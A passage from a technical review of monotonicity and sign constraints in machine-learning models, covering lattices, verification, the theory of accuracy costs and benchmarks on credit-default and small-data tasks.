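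Kitouni and colleagues allow negative weights but limit how steep the network can be, a design mentioned in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). If the network's slope with respect to a feature is never below −λ, adding λ times that feature to the output makes the total slope at least zero. With λ = 1, a slope of −0.7 becomes 0.3. Sartor and colleagues object that this approach relies on very specific activation functions.

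### Lattices and additive models

A lattice model is a look-up table that stores a value at each of several fixed points, called knots, and interpolates between them using weighted averages. With a single feature, this gives a curve made of straight segments. If the knots are at 0, 2 and 4 missed payments and the values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the prediction for three missed payments is 0.35. The curve never falls if and only if each knot's value is at least as high as the one before.

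Deng, Xie and colleagues, in *Lattice Linear Discriminant Analysis for Shape Constrained Classification* (2022), build an additive model from one such curve per feature. After each training step, they compute the differences between neighbouring knot values, set any negative differences to zero and rebuild the curve from its first value. For example, the knot values 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 become 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6.

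They call this a projection, but it doesn't give the nearest permitted curve, because removing a decrease raises every later value. Isotonic regression finds the nearest curve by averaging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, and here it gives 0.1, 0.35, 0.35, 0.5. Both results are monotone, but the convergence argument for clipped gradient steps depends on using the nearest point, so it doesn't apply to the simpler rule.

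A lattice over several features can also represent interactions between them. For monotonicity in one feature, neighbouring values along that feature's axis must be in order at every combination of the other features' knots. The number of values grows quickly with the number of knots, so ten features need 1,024 values with two knots each and 59,049 with three. *Lattice Function-Based Support Vector Machine for Shape-Constrained Classification* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists this growth and the need to choose the knots as the main drawbacks of lattices, and again uses one curve per feature.

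### Guaranteed and encouraged monotonicity

The methods above guarantee monotonicity by construction, because the algorithm can't produce a model that violates it. Another approach is to train an ordinary network and add a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction. For an increasing feature j, the penalty can be

λ × average of max(0, −slope of f with respect to xⱼ)

where the average is over the training cases. The network keeps its full flexibility, but a finite penalty may leave some violations even at those cases, and it doesn't measure the slope anywhere else. Sartor and colleagues therefore warn that such penalties enforce monotonicity only on data like the training set. This is a serious weakness where cases are scarce, as they were for long payment delays in the Taiwanese credit-card data.

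Formal verification can prove that a trained model is monotone, whereas a check on test cases can miss violations. An integer program or logic solver searches a whole range of inputs for a pair whose predictions are in the wrong order. If the search finishes without finding one, the model is monotone throughout that range. This proof is as good as one by construction, although training may never produce a model that passes. Sartor and colleagues class methods that combine penalties with verification as offering no guarantee, which is true of the training but not of a model that has passed. The main obstacle is computing time, which they say can be prohibitive.

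Modellers can also make a model monotone after training it. *Monotone Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) does this for whole trees with isotonic regression. In the first example, isotonic regression would replace the renters' values of 0.50 and 0.45 with their average, 0.475, if the two groups were equally large.

| Method | Does monotonicity hold for every possible input? |
|---|---|
| Trees with split checks, leaf limits and constant leaves | Yes |
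| LightGBM trees with linear models in the leaves | Not guaranteed |
| Non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations | Yes |
| Lattices and additive models with ordered knot values | Yes |
| Penalty on wrong slopes at training cases | Not guaranteed |
| Check on a sample of cases | Not guaranteed |
| Formal verification | Yes, within the range covered, if the model passes |
| Isotonic regression on all leaves or curves | Yes |

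Even a monotonicity guarantee that holds for every input covers only the features that the modeller constrained. The developers of InterpretML, a library that trains additive models by boosting, told Garve in the GitHub discussion *Monotone models* that enforcing monotonicity during boosting tended to shift the forbidden effect onto correlated features. If only the April payment delay is constrained, for example, the dip can appear in the curve for the May delay instead. The developers suggested training without constraints and then applying isotonic regression to the curves that should be monotone. This avoids the shift during training, but the other curves don't adjust to the correction afterwards.

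## What does theory predict about the effect on accuracy?

A sign or monotonicity constraint can never improve the best possible fit to the training data, so any gain must appear on new cases. The constrained algorithm chooses from a subset of the models open to the unconstrained one, so the lowest value its objective can reach is at least as high as without the constraint. The two values are equal if a best-fitting unconstrained model already satisfies the constraint.

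The result that a constraint can't improve the training fit applies only to the objective that the algorithm minimises, and only if the algorithm finds the minimum. A constrained logistic regression can't have a lower logistic loss on the training data than an unconstrained one, but it may misclassify fewer training cases. Tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time and rarely find the best tree, so a constraint can occasionally lead them to a better fit to the training data.

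### One coefficient clipped at zero

The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many samples, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. A sign constraint reduces variance by ruling out some of the values the estimate could take, but introduces bias.

Suppose the unconstrained estimate of a coefficient is unbiased and normally distributed. Measured in standard errors, the true value is θ and the estimate is θ + z, where z is a standard normal variable. The mean squared error is then 1, whatever θ is. If the coefficient must be at least zero, the estimate becomes max(0, θ + z), and there are two possibilities:

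- If z is above −θ, the estimate is positive and stays as it is. The squared error is z².
- If z is at or below −θ, clipping sets the estimate to zero. The squared error is θ².

Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(t) the probability of a value below t. The mean squared error is

∫ z²φ(z) dz, taken from −θ to infinity, + θ²Φ(−θ)

The derivative of −zφ(z) is z²φ(z) − φ(z), so the integral equals Φ(θ) − θφ(θ). This gives

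mean squared error = Φ(θ) − θφ(θ) + θ²Φ(−θ)

| True value, in standard errors | Probability of clipping | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| +1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 69% | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 84% | 1.08 | 0.07 | 1.24 |
| −2 | 98% | 2.01 | 0.01 | 4.04 |

If the true value is zero or positive, clipping a negative estimate to zero always moves it closer to the true value, so a constraint in the right direction can reduce the error but never increase it. The gain is largest when the true value is zero and almost disappears when the true value is two standard errors above zero.

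A constraint in the wrong direction can also reduce error. At θ = −0.5 the bias is considerable, but the fall in variance outweighs it. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives a break-even point of about θ = −0.84. Below that point the error grows roughly as θ², because the estimate is nearly always zero.

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the same constraint can help in a small sample and do harm in a large one. Suppose the true coefficient is −0.05 and the standard error is 1/√n for n cases:

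| Cases | True value, in standard errors | Mean squared error, unconstrained | Mean squared error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0066 |
| 400 | −1 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 |
| 10,000 | −5 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

The break-even point is at about 282 cases. Beyond that, the unconstrained estimate keeps improving with more data, while the constrained one stays near zero and its error settles at 0.05² = 0.0025. In the late-payments example, if the true value of the first coefficient is −0.28, a constraint increases the error with more than about 18 cases.

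### From the coefficient to the predictions

Estimating one coefficient more accurately may barely improve a model's predictions. For least squares with p coefficients, n cases and a noise variance of σ², the expected squared error on new outcomes for the same cases is σ²(1 + p/n). If the modeller constrains a single coefficient, p becomes p − 1 + m, where m is the mean squared error from the formula above. This holds even if the features are correlated, because the other coefficients adjust.

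With ten coefficients and 100 cases, constraining the sign of one coefficient whose true value is zero lowers the expected error from 1.100σ² to 1.095σ². Constraining all ten lowers it to 1.05σ² if their true values are all zero and the features are uncorrelated. Theory therefore predicts small gains unless the model has many coefficients relative to the number of cases.

A classifier's error rate is even less sensitive. It changes only when a score crosses the cut-off, so a better coefficient may not change any classifications.

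### Counting the classifiers that remain

Ustun and Rudin give a guarantee that applies directly to the error rate. If each coefficient must come from a finite set, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, there is a finite number K of classifiers.

Take one classifier chosen before anyone has seen the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). A learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all K of them. The probability that at least one exceeds the limit is at most K exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set satisfies

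true error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The square root is an allowance for overfitting. With ten coefficients, 1,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, it takes these values:

| Restriction on the ten coefficients | Allowance for overfitting |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers from −10 to 10 | 0.129 |
| The same, with every sign fixed | 0.116 |
| The same, with at most five features and free signs | 0.109 |
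| The same, with at most five features and every sign fixed | 0.100 |

Fixing all ten signs reduces the allowance by the same amount as adding 24 per cent more training cases. Limiting the model to five features reduces it further. Ustun and Rudin get such a limit from the penalty C₀ that SLIM adds for each feature. A model with no features has an error of at most 1 and incurs no penalty, so the optimal model never has more than 1/C₀ features.

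The allowance covers the worst classifier in the set and the least favourable data, so these figures don't predict the actual error. Real gaps between training and test error are usually much smaller. In the sleep apnea study, for instance, SLIM's false positive rate rose by only about one percentage point. A fall of 0.013 in an upper limit also doesn't mean the error falls by 0.013. Fixing all ten signs the wrong way would shrink the allowance by the same amount, and the mistake would show up only in the training error.

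Multiples of the same score are also counted as different classifiers. Ustun and Rudin refine the bound by counting only sets of coefficients with no common factor.

### Memorising random labels

Another way to measure a classifier's flexibility is to test how much noise it can memorise. Neuroscientists have studied this for the perceptron, a linear classifier that serves as a simple model of a nerve cell. Each coefficient represents a connection that either excites or inhibits the cell. Connections don't usually switch between the two, so a realistic model fixes the sign of each coefficient.

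A perceptron's storage capacity is the largest number of cases with random features and random labels that it can classify perfectly. *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* (Legenstein and Maass, 2008) reviews the earlier results. Gardner showed in 1987 that a large perceptron can store up to two random cases per coefficient. Amit, Campbell and Wong found in 1989 that fixing the coefficients' signs halves this to one. In a separate paper that year, they proved that a modified learning rule finds a perfect sign-constrained classifier whenever one exists.

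A counting argument explains the halving. Each training case requires a weighted sum of the p coefficients to have a certain sign. A sign constraint on one coefficient is equivalent to a training case in which that coefficient's feature is 1 and all others are 0. With 2p random requirements, the probability that some set of p coefficients satisfies them all is one half, and for large p this probability drops steeply as the number of requirements passes 2p. If p of the 2p requirements are sign constraints, only p can be random training cases. Constraining the sign of every coefficient would therefore almost certainly prevent a perceptron with 100 features from fitting 150 randomly labelled cases, which it could almost certainly fit without the constraints.

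At this limit, many coefficients are exactly zero. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) predicts that the coefficients' distribution consists of a spike at zero and the positive half of a bell curve. Clipping pure noise at zero produces the same distribution.

Sign constraints have little effect, however, on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of linear classifiers with many features. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases to which a family of classifiers can give every possible combination of labels. Learning theorists use it to bound the gap between training and true error when the family is infinite. For linear classifiers with p features and a free constant, it is p + 1, and Legenstein and Maass prove that fixing the sign of every coefficient lowers it only to p. With one feature, for example, unconstrained classifiers can label two different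 values in all four ways. Classifiers with a non-negative coefficient can't label the lower value positive and the higher one negative, so their VC dimension is 1.

The two measures differ because storage capacity describes typical random cases, while the VC dimension depends on the most favourable set. For ten features, one such set has ten cases, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A classifier with non-negative coefficients can label these cases in all 1,024 ways. But if ten borrowers are each at least as high as the previous one on every risk factor, a classifier that labels one of them high-risk must do the same for all who follow, so only 11 labellings are possible. Legenstein and Maass also drew random sets of p points with p features between 0 and 1. The fraction of sets that allowed every labelling fell exponentially as p increased.

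Requiring non-negative coefficients does not restrict a linear classifier if the features of every case add up to the same total T. The modeller can then add any number c to all the coefficients and subtract cT from the constant without changing any score, and a large enough c makes every coefficient positive. The features have a constant total when they are shares of a budget, or when each case belongs to exactly one of several categories and each category has its own coefficient.

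### When sign constraints replace a penalty

The same dependence on the data appears in the theory of non-negative least squares. Ordinary least squares can fit any outcomes perfectly, even pure noise, once there are as many independent features as cases. Modellers normally add a penalty to prevent this. Slawski and Hein show that sign constraints alone do not always prevent it. When the features are uncorrelated and the outcome is pure noise, non-negative least squares sets the negative coefficients to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This halves the amount of noise the model fits, but that amount still grows in proportion to the number of features.

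Requiring non-negative coefficients can limit overfitting when features are positively correlated. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99. With coefficients of 10 and −10, their effects nearly cancel and the predictions have a variance of only 2, so an unconstrained model can use such pairs to pick up small accidental differences between the features. With coefficients of 10 and 10, the variance is 398. Large non-negative coefficients therefore make the predictions vary widely and fit badly, unless the outcome varies in the same way.

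Slawski and Hein express this as a condition on weighted averages of the features, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Every such average must have a mean square of at least τ², a positive number that doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of features grows. If there are p standardised features and every pair has correlation r, the smallest mean square is r + (1 − r)/p. With 1,000 features, this is about 0.30 for r = 0.3 but only 0.001 for r = 0.

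When the condition holds, fitting noise with non-negative least squares is approximately the same as minimising a modified error plus τ² times the squared sum of the coefficients. Because the coefficients are non-negative, their sum is the quantity the lasso penalises. The constraint therefore acts as a penalty whose weight the modeller does not have to choose.

Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, independently reached the same condition. He adds that when some features should raise the outcome and others should lower it, the condition holds if features with the same direction are positively correlated and features with opposite directions are negatively correlated. Credit data may come close to this pattern if late payments tend to go with high debt and both tend to go with a low credit score. The pattern is not guaranteed,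 but a modeller can check the condition for any dataset by solving a small optimisation problem.

Classifiers usually have a free constant, which effectively subtracts each feature's mean. The features must therefore rise and fall together. It is not enough for them all to take positive values, as they do in some of the applications in this literature.

Under the condition, Slawski and Hein prove that the fitted model's error is at most that of the best sign-constrained model plus a term proportional to √(ln p / n). Going from 1,000 features to a million raises this square root by only about 41 per cent. The lasso has a bound of the same order, with better constants and without the condition on the features, but only if the modeller chooses a suitable penalty weight. Meinshausen assumes that the true coefficients have the required signs and that only s of them are non-zero. Under a further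 condition, also common in lasso theory, he proves that the total error of the coefficients is at most proportional to s√(ln p / n).

The error of the best sign-constrained model doesn't shrink with more data. This error is zero if the true coefficients have the assumed signs, and it is 0.028 of the outcome's variance in the late-payments example.

These results are for squared error. *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (Koike and Tanoue, 2017) extends them to other convex losses, including logistic loss. Its bound multiplies the excess loss of the best sign-constrained model by five instead of one, so the guarantee is much weaker if the signs are wrong.

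### Monotone functions of several features

The results so far assume a linear model. If the classifier can instead be any function that never decreases as a feature increases, the VC dimension is 1 with a single continuous feature, because only the threshold can vary, and infinite with two or more.

Cases along a falling diagonal, such as (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7), show why. In any pair of them, each case is higher than the other on one feature. A monotonicity constraint restricts the labels of two cases only if one is at least as high as the other on every feature, so it restricts none of these. A monotone function can therefore give them any combination of labels, and a diagonal can contain any number of cases.

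In *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, Kotłowski and Słowiński turn this into an example in which learning fails completely. All cases lie on the diagonal of a square, and a case is positive exactly when its first feature is at least one half. A monotone classifier can label every case correctly, but a new case is almost never comparable with any training case. A method that relies on monotonicity alone therefore gives all new cases the same label and is wrong half the time, however many training cases it has.

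Kotłowski and Słowiński also prove that this failure disappears if the features have a probability density and the true probability of a positive label is monotone. The error rate then approaches the lowest possible one as the sample grows. In *Monotonicity and connectedness in learning systems*, Sill (1998) explains why this is possible despite an infinite VC dimension. For many distributions of the features, the expected number of labellings that monotone functions can produce is small enough to limit the error. For example, among 10,000 cases spread uniformly over a square, the largest group in which no two are comparable has only about 200 members.

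Comparable pairs become rare as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and continuous, two random cases are comparable with probability 1/2 for two features and 1/512 for ten. Positive correlation between features makes comparable pairs more common, just as it strengthens the effect of sign constraints in linear models. With many unrelated features, most of the protection against overfitting has to come from the model's other limits, such as the depth of its trees.

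### When a constraint is nearly free

The loss of accuracy also depends on how clearly the data favour the models that the constraint rules out. It can be very small under underspecification, where many different models fit about equally well. If at least one model that satisfies the constraint has an objective within ε of the unconstrained minimum, the constraint raises the minimum by at most ε. The more varied the nearly optimal models are, the more likely one of them has the required signs.

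For least squares with standardised variables, a short formula gives the cost. Setting a coefficient b to zero and refitting the others raises the mean squared error on the training data by

b² × (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features can predict. In the late-payments example, this is 0.28² × (1 − 0.64), or about 0.028. Now suppose that the two features have correlations of 0.48 and 0.50 with default and 0.98 with each other. The coefficients are −0.25 and 0.75, so the first is almost as negative as before. Yet forcing it to zero costs only 0.0025, less than a tenth as much, because the second feature can take over nearly all of its role.

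Strong correlation between features doesn't by itself keep the loss of accuracy small. When the features' correlations with default were 0.3 and 0.5, raising the correlation between them to 0.9 made the constraint reduce accuracy more, because the data then gave clear evidence of a large negative coefficient. Dividing the increase in training error by the remaining error variance accounts for this, and gives approximately t²/n for a coefficient estimated from n cases to be t standard errors below zero. With 1,000 cases, the constraint increases training error by about 0.1 per cent if the estimate is one standard error below zero, and by about 0.4 per cent if it is two. These increases can add up, so constraining ten uncorrelated features with estimates one standard error below zero would increase training error by about 1 per cent.

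A constraint that barely affects the average error rate can still greatly change the predictions for some people. In Wang and Gupta's law school models, for example, a constraint can reverse the predictions for people with unusual combinations of marks.

When there are more features than cases, a sign constraint may not worsen the fit to the training data, but it may not prevent overfitting either. Slawski and Hein point out that non-negative coefficients can sometimes fit any outcomes perfectly in this setting. With 100 cases and 1,000 independent random features that are symmetric around zero, this is almost certain. Infinitely many perfect fits then satisfy every sign constraint, so the modeller still needs a penalty or some other rule to choose among them.

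## How much accuracy is lost or gained in practice?

Monotonicity constraints usually reduce the accuracy of boosted credit models only slightly, although there are exceptions. The most systematic evidence comes from Koklev's December 2025 benchmark. He trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models to predict default on five public datasets, with and without constraints, for 15 comparisons. The two models in each comparison had the same features, training cases and test cases, and he tuned them in the same way. For each model, he tried 625 combinations of four settings, such as learning rate and tree depth (256 on the largest dataset), and kept the one with the lowest logistic loss in cross-validation on the training data. Without equal tuning, a difference in accuracy could come from the settings instead of the constraints.

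### The price of monotonicity

The price of monotonicity is the relative worsening of a performance measure when the modeller adds constraints. For the AUC, where higher values are better, it is

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

For the Brier score, where lower values are better, the two terms in the numerator change places. A positive price means that the constraints did harm, and a negative price means that they helped. These are the averages over the three libraries:

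| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans between individuals) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit (consumer borrowers) | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit (credit cards) | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
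| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

In individual comparisons, the effect of the constraints on AUC ranged from a gain of 0.5 per cent, for CatBoost on German Credit, to a loss of 2.9 per cent, for LightGBM on the Polish companies dataset. The choice of library mattered less than the dataset. On average, AUC fell by 0.6 per cent for CatBoost and by 0.9 per cent for each of the other two libraries.

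A change in AUC looks smaller than it is when given as a percentage of the AUC, because a model that ranks cases at random already has an AUC of 0.5. If the AUC is 0.80, a 1 per cent loss is 0.008, which is 2.7 per cent of the model's advantage over chance.

The accuracy losses were small, with the clear exception of the Polish companies, and the AUC understates how much the constraints harmed those models. Koklev also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. By this measure, the models lost between 13.6 and 16.4 per cent.

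The two measures can diverge this much because only 4.7 per cent of the companies went bankrupt, or about 148 of the 3,151 in the test set. Suppose an unconstrained model puts ten bankrupt companies in the top ten places, and a constrained one moves 30 healthy companies above the tenth of them. That company still ranks above 99 per cent of the healthy ones, so the AUC hardly changes. But an analyst working down the list must now check 40 companies to find those ten bankruptcies, instead of ten.

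The 12.9 per cent rise in the Brier score is small in absolute terms but large relative to how much a model can improve on a constant prediction. Predicting a 4.7 per cent risk for every company would give a Brier score of about 0.045. If the unconstrained model scored 0.030, the constraints would raise its score to 0.034, and it would lose about a quarter of its improvement. This dataset also dominates the averages. For XGBoost, the mean increase in Brier score is 3.0 per cent over all five datasets and 0.6 per cent over the other four.

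Constraints can also improve one measure and worsen another. On the Lending Club data, they made CatBoost's ranking slightly worse (AUC fell by 0.1 per cent) and its probabilities slightly better (Brier score improved by 0.2 per cent). The confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero, but with 225,277 test loans even a trivial difference is statistically detectable.

Recent results for neural networks are similar to those for the large credit datasets. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, from October 2026, compares a monotone recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, with the better of two unconstrained sequence models. Across five experimental settings, the constraint changed the AUC by between −0.0004 and +0.0023. In the only setting where the AUC fell, the confidence interval for the change was −0.0009 to zero, so any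 harm was tiny.

### Reversing every direction

A small loss in performance could mean that the constraints were correct or that they hardly affected the model. To find out which, Koklev retrained XGBoost with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher credit rating could never lower the predicted risk. The mean loss in AUC rose from 0.9 to 8.6 per cent, and the mean worsening in Brier score rose from 3.0 to 11.0 per cent.

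| Dataset | Price in AUC, chosen directions | Price in AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

Reversed constraints usually force a model to ignore the constrained features, so the accuracy lost depends on how much the model needs them. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, mostly about payment history and debt, so a model that can make little use of six of them loses much of its information. On German Credit, the model can still use 16 unconstrained features, and the loss from reversed constraints is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

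The result for the Polish companies is harder to explain. Reversing all 41 constraints made the accuracy loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev concludes that constraints in either direction substantially reduce accuracy on this dataset. He also suggests that modellers should reconsider their constraints when these lose nearly as much accuracy as the reversed ones, and his own constraints for the Polish data come close to that point.

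One possible reason is that financial ratios overlap because they all come from the same accounts, so the 23 unconstrained ratios can replace much of what the others contribute. Another is that some of the 41 directions were wrong for this model. An accountant may be sure that a higher ratio of profit to assets goes with a lower risk of bankruptcy, but the constraint compares companies that match on the other 63 ratios, several of which may also involve profit or assets. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it reverses all the directions together. If 35 were right and six were wrong, reversing all 41 could still make the model worse overall.

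### Limits of the benchmark

Koklev split each dataset into training and test cases only once. To measure uncertainty, he drew 1,000 new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculated the performance lost to the constraints for each. The resulting intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Different training cases would have produced different trees, so the true uncertainty is larger. On German Credit, with 300 test cases and about 90 defaults, the interval for XGBoost already runs from −1.0 to 3.2 per cent, so it is unclear whether constraints help or harm on that dataset.

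The way Koklev chose the constraint directions probably makes the accuracy losses look smaller. He started from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked each direction against the training data, and left ambiguous features unconstrained. He kept the test data out of this check, but four of the five test sets are random samples from the same population as the training data, so a direction that fits the training data will usually fit the test data too. A modeller who takes directions from experts without such a check may lose more accuracy.

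Part of the measured loss in accuracy may also come from LightGBM's strict default, the midpoint rule, because Koklev tuned four settings for that library but not the choice of rule. LightGBM had the largest loss in AUC on the Polish data, where most features were constrained. A rule with looser limits on the leaves might have reduced that loss.

Lending Club provides the most realistic test because the training loans date from 2007 to 2015 and the test loans from 2017 and 2018, much as a bank trains a model on past loans and uses it on future applicants. The small loss of accuracy there is reassuring, though the test involved only three constraints.

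### Which borrowers gain and lose

Results for individual borrowers can change a lot even when the average does not. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) also used Lending Club data to train XGBoost with and without monotonicity constraints, then compared each borrower's predicted probability of default under the two models.

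The constraints pulled predictions towards the mean. A monotonicity constraint can have this effect because it replaces peaks and dips in the fitted function with flatter stretches. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, and Alonso-Robisco and colleagues attribute the constrained model's lower accuracy to this difference. For example, if a future defaulter's predicted risk falls from 0.30 to 0.22 while a reliable borrower's falls from 0.24 to 0.23, the model now ranks them in the wrong order. If all predictions had moved the same fraction of the way towards the mean, their order and the AUC would not have changed.

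In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for a general audience, team members de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report that the borrowers whose predicted risk rose from a low level were often younger people with higher incomes. The constrained model was also worse at identifying exceptionally safe and exceptionally risky applicants. They put the loss of accuracy "in the second decimal", which suggests a change of roughly 0.01. The other experiment on loans from the same platform found a loss of 0.1 per cent in AUC, which is at most 0.001. The two experiments used different sets of features, so the loss can vary considerably even within one loan portfolio.

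Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit. The article says more cautiously that the shifts may affect some demographic and economic groups more than others. Access depends on which applicants cross the lender's cut-off, so it can't be judged from the average shift in predicted risk. With a cut-off of 0.20, an applicant whose predicted risk rises from 0.05 to 0.08 still gets the loan, but one whose risk rises from 0.19 to 0.21 does not. The first applicant may still pay more if the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk.

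### Comparisons from before boosting libraries

Earlier results were mixed and are now mainly of historical interest. *Monotonicity Maintenance in Information-Theoretic Machine Learning Algorithms* (Ben-David, 1995) proposed choosing decision-tree splits based on both error and monotonicity. This made the trees significantly more monotone without reducing their accuracy. The method encourages monotonicity but doesn't guarantee it, so it can leave a violation where the data strongly support one.

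In *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009) reached a more negative conclusion than Ben-David had fourteen years earlier. They tested five ordinal classifiers, which are methods for classes with a natural order such as poor, fair and good, against three ordinary classifiers on fifteen real datasets. The ordinal classifiers had no meaningful statistical advantage over the corresponding ordinary methods, and those that guaranteed monotonicity had no meaningful advantage over a rule that relies on the most common class.

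The first finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The lack of a clear advantage doesn't show that monotonicity does harm, and fifteen datasets give a statistical test little power. In a sign test, for example, one method would have to do better on at least 12 of the 15 datasets for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

The comparison with the majority rule is more damaging, because that rule ignores every feature. Comparable cases may have been too rare, as in Kotłowski and Słowiński's example. Modern boosted trees add monotonicity to a method that already predicts well, so the 2009 result is weak evidence about them.

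### When there are few training cases

The largest gains come from experiments with very little data. Kato and colleagues tried to predict whether the level of *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, exceeded a set limit in river water. Measuring *E. coli* in a laboratory takes hours and requires expensive reagents, but sensors can measure some other water properties immediately. The team took 177 measurements between December 2011 and April 2013, 88 of them above the limit.

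Kato and colleagues used knowledge from water engineering to constrain the sign of every coefficient in a support vector machine. Six features, including water temperature and the amount of suspended solids, could only raise the prediction. The others, including dissolved oxygen and the flow rate, could only lower it. *E. coli* counts are highest near a neutral pH of 7, so a single sign constraint on pH would not fit. To let sign constraints express this rise and fall, they replaced pH with two features, the distance above 7 and the distance below 7, and required both coefficients to be zero or negative.

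The model had ten features, and each training set contained only ten cases. In 10,000 random draws, with the other 167 cases used for testing, the average results were as follows:

| Measure | Without constraints | With constraints | Draws improved | Draws worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.810 | 0.863 | 8,932 | 796 |
| Precision where it equals recall | 0.757 | 0.808 | 7,349 | 1,069 |

These constraints raised the AUC by 6.5 per cent. The large number of draws makes the averages precise for this dataset, but every draw comes from the same 177 measurements, so the averages do not show how large the gain would be in another river. *Learning Sign-Restricted Linear Classifier for Prediction of Escherichia coli Counts* (Kobayashi, Sano and Kato, 2017) also reports better AUCs with sign constraints, both on this task and in recognising ribosomal proteins. The two papers share authors and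 the river data, so they are not independent evidence.

Having few training cases relative to features matters more than having few cases overall. In a second experiment, Kato and colleagues predicted the functions of 3,583 yeast proteins, using about half of them for training. Each protein's features were its similarities to the training proteins, so there were as many features as training cases, nearly 1,800. Similarity to a training protein could only raise the score if that protein had the function being predicted, and could only lower it otherwise.

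In 100 repetitions of the experiment for each of 12 protein functions, the constrained model had the higher AUC every time. The average gain was about 0.05. Gains for individual functions ranged from 0.011, where the unconstrained model reached 0.901, to 0.095, where it reached 0.618. For one function, the unconstrained AUC was 0.492, slightly worse than guessing, and the constraints raised it to 0.535. The signs came from the training proteins' labels and the general idea that similar proteins have similar functions, so nobody had to supply 1,800 expert judgements.

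In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012, first presented in 2005) trained Bayesian networks on sets of 1 to 50 cases. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A monotonicity constraint on an arrow means that raising the first variable, with the others fixed, never makes high values of the second less likely.

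The networks' arrows and directions came from general knowledge and earlier publications, without examination of the data. The five datasets covered fuel consumption, car purchases, diabetes, breast tumours and survival after breast cancer surgery. Five others were excluded because their networks were too difficult to fit. Accuracy was measured on a held-out third of the data, with 50 training sets drawn for each training size.

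Networks with plain monotonicity constraints were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, unconstrained networks with the same arrows at nearly every training-set size. On very small training sets the two often tied, but both usually did better than naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Much of the advantage over naive Bayes at those sizes therefore came from the expert arrows. On the fuel data, the constraints made little difference when each feature had only two levels, but they helped with three or five levels and more training cases. More levels mean more table entries to estimate from the same data.

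A plain constraint still allows a variable to have no effect, so Altendorf and colleagues also tried a margin, which requires the probabilities to differ by a minimum amount. If two features with three levels each affect the outcome, there are four steps from the lowest combination to the highest, so a total margin of 0.2 requires a difference of at least 0.05 per step. On the tumour data, a total margin of 0.1 improved accuracy for small training sets. But the networks with margins improved more slowly as the training set grew, because the margin still applied where the true difference was smaller.

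The experts' assumptions failed on the surgery data. Altendorf and colleagues expected survival to become less likely with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and more likely in later years. In the 306 records, however, older and younger patients both had a high chance of survival, and no single feature was clearly related to the outcome. Naive Bayes and a rule that always predicts survival were the most accurate methods at every training size up to 50 cases. Altendorf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the network's arrows and partly to the assumed directions of the monotonic relationships.

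### Correct signs without fitted weights

A more extreme option is to fix the signs of the coefficients and not fit their sizes at all. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected early evidence on this approach. One of his models predicted happiness in a relationship as the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Among 27 people, this difference had a correlation of 0.40 with their own ratings of happiness, although neither rate alone had a statistically significant correlation with those ratings.

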